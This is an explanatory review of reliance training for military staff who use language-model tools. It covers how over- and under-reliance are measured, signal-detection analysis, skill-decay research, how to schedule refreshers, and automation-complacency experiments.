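# Durability and transfer of reliance training across tasks and AI model updates

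## What reliance training teaches and how its effects are measured

Reliance training is instruction or practice meant to teach people when to act on the output of an automated system, when to check it first and when to reject it. Armed forces have a reason to give this training to staffs that use language-model tools, which write text on request, because the tools' mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. A planning officer may have a few minutes to decide whether a machine-written summary can go into a commander's briefing. Training can prepare officers for that decision, but what they learn may not last. Officers go months without practice, move to other tasks and tools, and work under stress. The supplier may also replace the model behind a tool, sometimes without notice, and the new model may make errors in places that users have learned not to check. Much of the evidence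 on these questions comes from aviation, laboratories, hospitals and schools, so how well it applies to military staff work has to be judged case by case.

### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance means acting on a system's output, while trust is a belief about the system, and the two don't always match. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured them separately. They asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI assistant from 0 to 10 after every problem, and recorded whether they switched to the assistant's answer on the next one. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

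Those are the two ways of going wrong. Calibrated reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting or checking those that are likely to be wrong. The departures from it have simple formulas:

- over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates have different denominators, so one cannot be calculated from the other. A person who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on over-reliance and 0% on under-reliance.

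Researchers differ in which outputs they count when measuring reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the problems on which the user's own first answer differed from the assistant's. This method suits a doctor who has already formed a diagnosis. An officer reading the summary of a document he has never opened has no first answer, so counting every output fits staff work better. Figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

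An invented planning staff makes the formulas concrete. It receives 1,000 outputs a month from a language-model tool: 800 summaries of single documents and 200 estimates pieced together from conflicting reports. The tool errs mostly in the estimates, so trainers teach the staff to check every estimate and skip the summaries, which saves 800 checks a month. Suppose the officers follow the rule to the letter and never throw out a right estimate. Under-reliance is then zero, and

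over-reliance = 1 − (share of all errors that lie in the estimates × share of those errors that a check catches).

If 90% of an AI tool's errors are in its estimates, and staff catch 90% of those but none of the others, they accept 19% of all errors (1 − 0.81), which is their over-reliance rate. Training affects how staff check the tool's output, but a model update can change where the errors are overnight through negative flips, which are items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Over-reliance can therefore rise even when staff remember all of their training.

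### Discernment or mere suspicion

Over-reliance may fall after a course because trainees have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or only because they have become more suspicious of all outputs. A fall alone therefore doesn't show that the training succeeded.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer picks a signal out of noise, separates these. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to distinguish. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the signal and noise distributions, in standard deviations; at zero the observer cannot tell them apart. The criterion is the threshold at which the observer says yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice by treating acceptance of correct advice as a hit and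 acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. The hit rate H is then 1 minus under-reliance, and the false-alarm rate F is over-reliance. With z standing for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept it. The following example shows how two imaginary courses could affect the same group.

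| | d′ | c | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 84% |
| After a course that improves discernment | 2 | −0.5 | 31% | 93% |
| After a course that only raises suspicion | 1 | 0 | 31% | 69% |

A test made up only of wrong outputs measures only F. Both courses score 31% on it, and no analysis can recover two unknowns from that one number. Trainers run this kind of test when they use seeded errors (known mistakes placed in a system's output) and count only the errors that trainees catch. They also need to count how many right outputs the trainees rejected.

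This happens with real courses too. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT (the control group) or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four of them right and four wrong. The trained group accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, against 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right ones, against 19.1%, which was a statistically significant difference. Applying the formulas to the group averages gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the control group and 0.4 for the trained group, and a c of about −0.5 and −0.15 respectively. This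 is a rough calculation on a very small sample, but the result looks much more like suspicion than discernment. If all the recommendations had been wrong, the study would have shown only a modest change in the desired direction.

People sometimes need to be more suspicious of AI advice and sometimes less, so trainers need to know how much a group already relies on it before deciding what to teach. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, these people were too reluctant to take its advice, and training them to be more cautious would have made them worse. They were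 also poor at telling good advice from bad, and in the datasets where the AI explained its answers, the explanations brought no clear overall improvement.

### What a trainee takes away

If the planning staff's course works, an officer could leave with a belief about the tool's overall accuracy, such as "this tool is right about nineteen times in twenty". He could also learn reliance cues, which are features of a task or an output that he reads as signs that the output is right or wrong. For example, "built from conflicting reports" is a cue to check the output, and "summary of one document" is a cue to pass it on. Or he could learn a verification habit, a routine he can use without knowing a particular system's errors, such as opening the source and finding the sentence that supports the claim.

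Most courses probably mix these. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. It also suggests plain-language reports of expected model behaviour to correct people's guesses about where else a model will do well. Such reports give users beliefs and cues. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, emphasise habit more. In a two-hour workshop, French pupils aged 13 to 15 heard how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, judging the answer and deciding whether to revise or ask again.

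The distinction matters because each kind of learning can last or fail without the others. An update might move errors from the estimates to the summaries without changing the total. The officer's belief about overall accuracy would still be true, but his cues would be wrong, and the better he remembered them, the more errors he would let through. A habit of opening the source would still work because it doesn't depend on how the old model behaved. But it takes time on every output, so a busy officer may drop it even though he remembers that he should do it. He also can't use it when he has no source to open.

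Beliefs about accuracy have their own weakness because they compete with experience. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 British adults different introductions to an AI system for classifying skin lesions, then had each of them judge 15 of its predictions. The set of predictions a person saw explained far more of the variation in trust judgments than the introduction did. Those judgments also did not move steadily closer to the system's real performance over the 15 cases. All the outcomes were self-reported, so the experiment provides evidence about belief but not about reliance. It suggests that the first outputs the planning staff see may influence their beliefs more than an accuracy figure from a course.

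### Retention, transfer and the study that would measure them

Retention is how much of a trained skill remains after a period without training. Transfer is the use of that skill on a task, on a system or in a setting that differs from the training. Transfer is near when the difference is small, as when the planning staff checks estimates about a new region with the same tool. It is far when several things differ at once, as when the staff uses another vendor's tool to check logistics tables instead of intelligence reports while its headquarters is under attack. Near and far transfer differ by degree, so a claim of transfer means little without a description of what changed.

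Measuring durability or transfer takes a fairly demanding study. Researchers assign people at random to training or no training, so that keener officers don't all end up in the trained group. They test everyone before the course and again straight after it. Months later they retest both groups, because the untrained officers will have learned something from using the tool in the meantime. To measure transfer, they add a task or system that the course didn't cover. Every test mixes right and wrong outputs, with enough wrong ones to be informative. With four wrong outputs per person, as in Puppart and Aru's experiment, an individual's over-reliance can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

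Durability is then the share of the initial gain that remains at the delayed test. The gain at any date is the untrained group's over-reliance minus the trained group's, and durability is the gain at the delayed test divided by the gain just after the course. If untrained officers accept 50% of wrong outputs throughout, while trained officers accept 20% just after the course and 35% six months later, the gain falls from 30 percentage points to 15, so half of it remains. But the trained officers would also score 35% at six months if both groups had accepted 35% throughout and the course had had no effect. A delayed score alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the ratio is meaningless when the initial gain is close to zero. The same calculation applies to under-reliance, where a course may do lasting harm.

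Evaluations of reliance training also have to measure behaviour, because self-reports may not reflect it. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students given the longer text rated themselves better informed about using ChatGPT wisely (3.42 against 2.77 on a four-point scale) but then rejected nearly twice as many correct answers as the other group. Clerc and colleagues found that questionnaires about AI and about pupils' awareness of their own thinking did not robustly predict what the pupils did. Srinivasan and Thomason's trust ratings did track reliance, but they were collected after every problem and concerned the specific assistant in use, unlike an end-of-course feedback form.

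Clerc and colleagues' study has several of the required parts. It tested 116 pupils two days after the workshop, on science problems they had not rehearsed. Half of the suggested prompts were good and half left out necessary information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, and 74.4% of the good ones, compared with 79.2%. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question about twice as often as the control group (59.2% against 27.9%). This is encouraging evidence that a practised routine can carry over to new tasks, at least for two days. But whole classes were assigned to groups by timetable, there was no behavioural test beforehand, and the difference between the workshop's effects on acceptance of poor and good prompts was not statistically significant. The researchers call for longer studies of retention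 and transfer.

### The physicians with twenty hours of training

A 2025 trial of physicians in Pakistan comes closer to staff work because it involved professionals using an optional tool under time pressure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

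NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. According to the trial's registry entry, also titled *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings for and against each, and for sensible next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice that included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so the loss on the three faulty ones was presumably larger. The scores measure diagnostic reasoning and cannot be converted into a share of wrong outputs accepted.

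Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, concluded that formal AI literacy training does not prevent automation bias (uncritical acceptance of automated output) and that the solution isn't better education. The trial shows that at least some trained physicians still follow errors. It doesn't show what the course achieved, because every participant had taken it and the researchers randomised only the advice. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, which would mean the course did nothing against these errors, or they might have lost 28, which would mean it halved the loss.

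Telling these apart takes four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and faulty advice. The effect of the course is the untrained physicians' loss from faulty advice minus the trained physicians' loss. An armed force could run this experiment on its own officers by delaying the course a few months for a random half of an intake and testing everyone before that half attends.

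Two related trials also do not measure the effect of training, because all their participants were trained. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 more, who worked with ChatGPT-5.1 output containing deliberately inserted errors. A random half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), an effect of the added information rather than the training.

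## How trained judgment fades and when to refresh it

Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the workshop, which is too soon for much forgetting. But a staff officer may take a course in spring and not need the training until an autumn exercise. Psychologists use "skill decay" to mean the loss of a trained skill over a period without use. They have measured it across gaps of more than a year, though mostly for skills very different from judging a machine-written estimate.

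"Without use" needs some care here. An officer may work with a language model every day and still get no practice in checking, because passing an output on exercises nothing that the course taught. For the skill of checking, those months count as a gap. (Long use of a reliable tool can also wear down checking in people who remember perfectly well how to do it, but that is a different process from forgetting.)

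### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results on adults who learned a task, took a test, and retook it after a gap with no practice. The paper expresses each loss as an effect size, d, which is the average retest score minus the average score just after training, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of −1 means the average person at retest scores about the same as someone at the 16th percentile did just after training.

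| Time without practice | Results | d |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row comes from different experiments with different tasks, and half of all the results come from gaps of a week or less, so the rows don't form a forgetting curve that could be used to set a refresher date. People don't lose a full standard deviation in a week and then recover a third of it by the second month, as the figures would imply if they did. The figures do support the conclusion that losses are large and can come early. Across the eight rows, longer gaps go with bigger losses, but only loosely (a correlation of −0.51).

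The paper's abstract gives a d of −1.4 for gaps of over a year, a slightly larger loss than the −1.27 in its table. This is a severe loss, because it means the typical participant had dropped below about 92% of the group's original scores. The discussion describes it as performance at less than 92% of the earlier level, which is easy to misread as a mild loss. The 92% is almost certainly the share of a normal distribution that lies above a point 1.4 standard deviations below the average. The loss can't be converted into a percentage of skill remaining.

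People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and about three times as much on tasks scored on accuracy as on tasks scored on speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Checking a language model's output is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. People retested in the setting where they had trained lost 0.94 standard deviations, while those retested in a changed setting lost 2.07. The second figure rests on only four results, but it suggests that officers trained in a classroom may lose more of their skill when they have to check outputs in a command post. All these comparisons combine short and long gaps between training and retesting, and 88% of the data came from laboratories.

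A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers 111 effects and reports a much smaller average loss of −0.38. For gaps longer than a day, losses ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, again with no clear linear relationship with time. Decay was greatest in tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical ones, which roughly describes checking a summary against its source.

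The two reviews disagree about whether skills decay faster on tasks that follow a fixed sequence with a definite end, like a preflight check, or on open-ended tasks, like problem solving. Arthur and colleagues expected faster decay on fixed-sequence tasks but found the reverse (−0.71, against −1.04 for open-ended tasks). The later analysis did find faster decay on fixed-sequence tasks. These results don't give course designers firm grounds to expect either a checklist or a freer style of assessment to last longer. A far larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, but it covers skills that involve movement, so it can't settle the question for judgment either.

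### What slows the loss

Overlearning means continuing to practise after one can already do the task. If an officer needs ten practice outputs before he catches every error in a set, another ten would be 100% overlearning. The extra repetitions probably make the response more automatic and give more chances for correction. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Arthur and colleagues found that overlearning had a moderate benefit for retention. Their own data could add little because 83% of the results had no information on overlearning.

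The benefit of extra training may also disappear over time. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised keeping a pointer on a moving target for either one hour or eight. The eight-hour group performed better at first, but after two years without practice the two groups did equally well. In a companion experiment with 538 students, those with more training needed proportionately fewer trials to return to their old level. Extra training can therefore speed up relearning even after its effect on performance has disappeared.

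Unlike overlearning, spacing out practice adds no training time. People usually retain more from two hours of practice spread over three weeks than from two hours in one afternoon. Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it more than rereading it does. A staff refresher should therefore begin with AI outputs to judge, and slides should come afterwards, if at all.

*Using a Model to Compute the Optimal Schedule of Practice* describes a trade-off in how far apart to space sessions. Wider gaps improve long-term recall but make the learner more likely to fail to recall an item at the next session. An algorithm that balanced these effects for each item produced large improvements in both recall and recall speed. *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models* notes that successful applications of spacing research in education and training are rare,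 despite a century of experiments.

### Two military methods for predicting retention

In the 1980s, the US Army studied when to retrain soldiers. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) has trainers score a task by answering ten questions about it. A table converts the total score into the share of a unit that could still do the task correctly, week by week up to 26 weeks and month by month up to a year. A low score means fast forgetting. The Army Research Institute commissioned the method and used field tests of soldiers to derive and check it.

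The questions can be applied to language-model tools, although they weren't designed for them. In a hypothetical task, an officer checks a machine-written summary by opening its source, finding the supporting passage, and comparing the two, then accepts the summary or sends it back. He works from memory in one version of the task, and in the other he has a well-made card that lists the steps and the kinds of error to look for.

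| Question | Possible points | From memory | With a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a job or memory aid? | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| How good is it? | 1–56 | skipped | 25 |
| How many steps? | 0–25 | 14 | 14 |
| Must they follow a sequence? | 0–10 | 5 | 5 |
| Does the task itself reveal mistakes? | 0–22 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there a time limit? | 0–40 | 40 | 40 |
| How heavy are the mental demands? | 0–37 | 3 | 3 |
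| How many facts to memorise? | 0–20 | 13 | 18 |
| How hard are they to remember? | 0–34 | 12 | 31 |
| How much motor skill? | 0–16 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 89 | 139 |

The manual's worked example has a score of 140, for which the table predicts that 36% of soldiers could still do the task after 16 weeks. The version with the card has almost the same score, and the version without it would do worse. This forecast deserves little weight for staff officers, since the method comes from soldiers' tasks such as assembling a weapon. The points are more useful for showing what a trainer can change, and the card adds 50 of them. An officer doing this task gets no sign that he has missed an error, whereas a soldier who changes a wheel badly finds out when it won't turn.

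The example earns 40 points for the time limit only because the imagined test is untimed. Rose and colleagues tell trainers to rate the task as it appears in the test, even if it is harder on the job. A rating based on an untimed annual test could therefore predict good retention of a skill that officers will mostly use in a hurry.

The Predictive Performance Equation, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, bases its predictions on the learner instead of the task. It uses a person's training history to predict their score at a future date, as Jastrzembski, Addis and colleagues explain in *Prediction Intervals for Performance Prediction*. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark list the three regularities behind it: performance rises with practice, falls with the time since practice, and lasts longer when practice is spread out. Both the rise and the fall follow power laws, so change is quick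 at first and then slows. Sense, Krusmark and Jastrzembski discuss using the equation in systems that prescribe a training schedule for each individual.

Gluck and colleagues report that researchers have validated the equation on tasks ranging from learning pairs of items to medical skills. To use it for reliance training, an armed force would need several dated scores per officer, because the equation can extrapolate very little from a single end-of-course mark.

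### Learning to judge claims

Studies of how people judge claims, summarised in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), are more relevant to reliance training than studies of machine-gun assembly, but their results on durability are mixed. Corrections, media-literacy training, reminders to think about accuracy and "inoculation" (showing people weakened examples of misleading techniques in advance) all improve responses to false claims. Where researchers measured how long this lasted, as Maertens and colleagues did in 2021, the effects faded within weeks or months. But two other teams used school lessons and a podcast to teach rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, and the rules still helped a year later.

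Part of the difference may lie in what people learned. A reminder to think about accuracy makes someone more alert, but alertness wears off. A person can deliberately recall a rule such as "ask whether the people in the study resemble the people the claim is about" and apply it to a new topic. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two sets of studies also differed in their audiences, materials and tests. Training that still helped a year later may also have lost a good part of its initial benefit. If the explanation is right, the effects of a course that gives officers a few explicit checks should last longer than those of one that mainly makes them wary.

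Trattner, of the University of Bergen, offers a more precise account of why people retain such rules. He proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they carry out themselves, whatever prompted those checks. In his setting, an AI assistant judges whether some evidence supports a claim, the learner responds, and another source then gives a correct explanation. A learner who trusts the assistant can copy its verdict and be right without practising anything.

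Two equations carry the argument. The learner's belief about the assistant's reliability is

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + m) ÷ (κ + n)

where n is the number of verdicts the learner has seen, m is how many of them proved right, and κ is how many verdicts' worth of weight he gives to what he was told. Suppose an instructor says that a tool is right 80% of the time, and an officer gives that statement the weight of ten verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row his estimate is (8 + 20) ÷ 30, or 93%. If four of the 20 had been wrong, it would have stayed at 80%. A warning that experience never confirms loses its force, and sooner for people who gave it little weight to begin with.

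The probability that he checks a given claim is

q = T + (1 − T) × h

T is 1 if the officer can't complete the exercise without a check and 0 if he could copy the verdict. The function h decreases with perceived reliability and the effort of checking, and increases with the officer's confidence in his own judgment. When T is 1, q is 1 whatever he thinks of the tool.

Each check strengthens the rule in memory, while reading an explanation without a check strengthens it only a small fraction as much. That strength fades with time. Strength added while the rule is already strong fades faster, so under the model, spaced sessions work better.

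Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims in three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. He repeated this with 1,000 sets of parameter values.

| Practice with | Claims checked | Gain at 90 days, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that is always right, and said to be | 16% | baseline |
| The same assistant, said to make errors | 40% | 2.4 |
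| An assistant that does make errors | 57% | 3.6 |
| An always-right assistant and a task that requires a check | 100% | 5.8 |

These numbers are not evidence that people learn this way, because the theory is an untested model supported only by simulation, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Trattner acknowledges that the direction of each gain follows from how he built the model, and that only the sizes depend on the parameters. He also summarizes earlier research in which warnings about an automated aid protected people less than seeing it fail, which is a reason to doubt the second row.

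It would also be hard to rule out the rival theory that people who doubt an assistant learn more from each check because they check more thoroughly or pay more attention to the correction. The two theories predict different test scores only when the task forces everyone to check. In one simulation where doubt raised the value of a check by half, the predictions differed by 0.5 points, which would be hard to detect in a real experiment.

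The simulated test also differs from staff work. It measures judgment without an assistant and takes the choice of rule as given, whereas an officer has the tool's fluent answer in front of him and has to notice for himself that it needs checking. Officers also rarely get a correct explanation after every decision. The theory still suggests an easy change that trainers could try. Instead of asking officers whether a summary is acceptable, trainers could ask them to mark the sentence in the source that supports its main claim. Officers could then no longer pass the exercise by trusting a tool that happens to be right.

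### Setting a refresher date

Suppose a staff catches 80% of seeded errors just after a course and 60% after 90 days without practice, and its commander wants a refresher before the rate drops below 70%. If the staff faces 50 real errors a month and catches them at the same rate as seeded ones, it would miss 10 a month just after the course and 15 a month once the rate falls to 70%.

The answer depends on the shape of the curve between the two measurements. With t as days since the course, two common choices are:

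- exponential: catch rate = 80% × e^(−kt). To pass through 60% at day 90, k must be ln(80/60) ÷ 90, or about 0.0032. The rate reaches 70% after ln(80/70) ÷ k ≈ 42 days.
- power: catch rate = 80% × (1 + t)^(−b). Here b must be ln(80/60) ÷ ln(91), or about 0.064. The rate reaches 70% after (80/70)^(1/b) − 1 ≈ 7 days.

Two measurements aren't enough to determine when a refresher is due. An exponential curve, which loses the same proportion every day, and a power curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out, both fit the two measurements perfectly, but the exponential curve puts the refresher at six weeks and the power curve puts it at one. Untrained officers would presumably catch some errors, and if the exponential curve levels off at 50% instead of falling towards zero, the date moves to day 33.

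A third measurement would help a good deal. At day 30, the exponential curve predicts a catch rate of 73% and the power curve predicts 64%. One officer's score on ten seeded errors can't distinguish between these predictions, since it could easily be 15 points off by luck. Testing twenty officers on ten errors each would reduce the margin to about six points either way, or somewhat more because results from the same officer tend to be similar.

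Taking the day-30 test is itself retrieval practice, so it will probably improve a person's score at day 90. An evaluation can avoid this problem by testing everyone right after the course, then a random half at day 30 and the other half at day 90. Each test should again mix correct and incorrect outputs, so that people who have only become more suspicious of the AI don't appear to have retained the skill.

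Until a staff has such data, it is safer to plan refreshers around the earlier date, which needn't mean a weekly course. Officers could spend a few minutes judging a dozen outputs, some with seeded errors, and then see the answers. This would give them spaced practice and give trainers another measurement of how quickly the skill fades. If the scores hold steady, the next gap can be longer.

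## How long use of a reliable tool wears down checking

Daily use of a reliable tool can lead officers to stop checking its summaries, even when they remember how. Human-factors researchers call this complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that has long been reliable. A refresher can restore a forgotten skill, but it does less for officers who still have the skill and don't use it. Daily use also gives officers who do check little practice at catching errors, because a good tool makes few.

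### Why checking stops paying

Suppose the planning staff's tool makes an error in 1% of its single-document summaries. If the officers check all 800 in a month and miss nothing, they find 8 errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, they find an average of 0.8 errors from the same 800 checks, and none in nearly half of all months.

Every check takes time, and a check that finds nothing has no visible benefit, so officers check less. They then see fewer errors, which makes checking look even less useful. If the staff checks only a quarter of the summaries from the tool with the 1% error rate, it finds about 2 of the 8 errors. The other 6 go into briefings, where nobody may ever notice them. Few people keep count of what they check, so an officer may remember "two errors in 800 summaries" instead of two in the 200 that the staff checked, and think the tool errs a quarter as often as it does.

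Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe two opposing feedback loops in *Misuse of automation*. In the first, correct advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and if nothing goes wrong the user has even less reason to check. In the second, a failure that the user notices lowers trust and increases checking again. With a very reliable tool, such failures may be too rare to keep the user checking.

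Some of the decline is sensible. A check pays when

probability of an error × cost of missing it > cost of the check

assuming that the check would catch the error. Say a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error costs 10 hours of rework. At a 1% error rate, a check saves 6 minutes on average, so it just pays. At 0.1% it saves 36 seconds, and the officer does better to skip it. If the error could send a convoy down a mined road, though, the check pays at either rate.

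Each officer applies the rule with his own figures, which can lead him to stop checking too soon. Checking takes his own time, while the convoy bears the consequences of a miss. He also has little evidence about the error rate. If he checks 80 summaries from the tool with the 1% error rate, he has a 45% chance of finding no errors. In the example with 10 hours of rework, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate drops below about 0.8%. He would need around 360 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and he will probably have stopped checking long before then.

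### Experiments on constant and changing reliability

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a US Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants steered a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They knew that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, with some having a system that corrected 14 of the 16 faults and others one that corrected 9. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

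One group used automation whose reliability kept changing, and the other used automation whose reliability was constant. The groups' detection of the automation's misses did not differ significantly in the first block but did in every later block. After the fourth block, the changing-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the misses, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off and left all the faults to the participants. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

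The rarity of faults does not seem to explain this. People do miss a larger share of rare targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, than of common ones, largely because they become readier to answer "nothing there", which signal detection theory calls a criterion shift. But participants whose system constantly handled 9 of 16 faults had 7 to catch in every block, and they did worse than those whose system varied, who had an average of 4.5. They also did no better than participants who had only 2 to catch, which fits poorly with a loop in which people check more when they see more errors. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a system early on, and that unchanging behaviour reinforces it. However, only six people worked at each constant level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two levels.

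Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that the disadvantage of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when participants only had to monitor the system, and they then detected failures very efficiently. Complacency in these experiments therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct attention than an inability to stay alert. Staff officers usually have more than one task, so the version with competing tasks is the better guide to their work. A language model's accuracy varies between tasks, but its prose stays equally fluent, so an officer may experience its accuracy as constant.

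Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency about automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some training does reduce it, so this conclusion is right only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

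### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

A Berlin research group ran several experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, and had other small tasks to do at the same time.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students on this simulation. All of them learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had detected. In the test, the aid worked correctly on nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared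 with 18% of those who had experienced unreported faults in training.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the difference was almost gone (22% against 18%). The students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one themselves and learned much the same lesson, though learning it from a real fault would have had serious consequences.

The training had no effect on a different kind of error. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, at almost the same rate in both groups. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of silent failures. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing wrong.

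| Failures met in training | Checking the aid's diagnoses | Looking for faults when the aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | more thorough | no change |
| Silent failures | no change | more frequent |

In a language model's summary, the nearest equivalents of a wrong diagnosis and a silent failure are a false statement and the omission of an important fact. If the Berlin results carry over, officers trained only on invented facts will get better at checking what a summary contains but will keep overlooking what it leaves out, so their training would need to include both kinds of error. This is a reasonable inference, but it comes from small groups of students using a very different kind of aid. It would be easy to test.

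Reichenbach and colleagues then looked at how good and bad experiences add up. They had 88 engineering students work with the same kind of aid for either 30 minutes or two hours. For half the students in each condition, the first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received correct diagnoses (five in the short condition and twenty in the long one) before a final wrong one. About 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

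The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 27% followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 14% after twenty, the opposite of what the loop predicts. In the group that saw no failures, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but members kept checking about 92% of the necessary gauges throughout. They had trained thoroughly and could check with a few clicks, and the experiment lasted only two hours. It gives good evidence that one early failure makes people more careful for a couple of hours. It doesn't support the idea that each further success reduces checking, though months of staff work might still do so.

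The study also showed that people can check and still miss the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every gauge they needed. When the researchers questioned them straight afterwards, 4 of the 5 seemed not to have taken in what the gauges showed. A log of how often officers open the source document could therefore look reassuring even as their checking got worse.

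### When the user's own judgment weakens

An officer can check a summary by finding the passage that supports it. An estimate pieced together from conflicting reports may have no such passage, so he has to weigh the reports himself. If the tool has written all his estimates for a year, he may have become worse at weighing reports, and would then miss errors even when he checked.

This loss is hard to measure. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people may do worse without a tool simply because they no longer have its help. To show that using the tool changed them, researchers have to compare them with similar people who worked without it.

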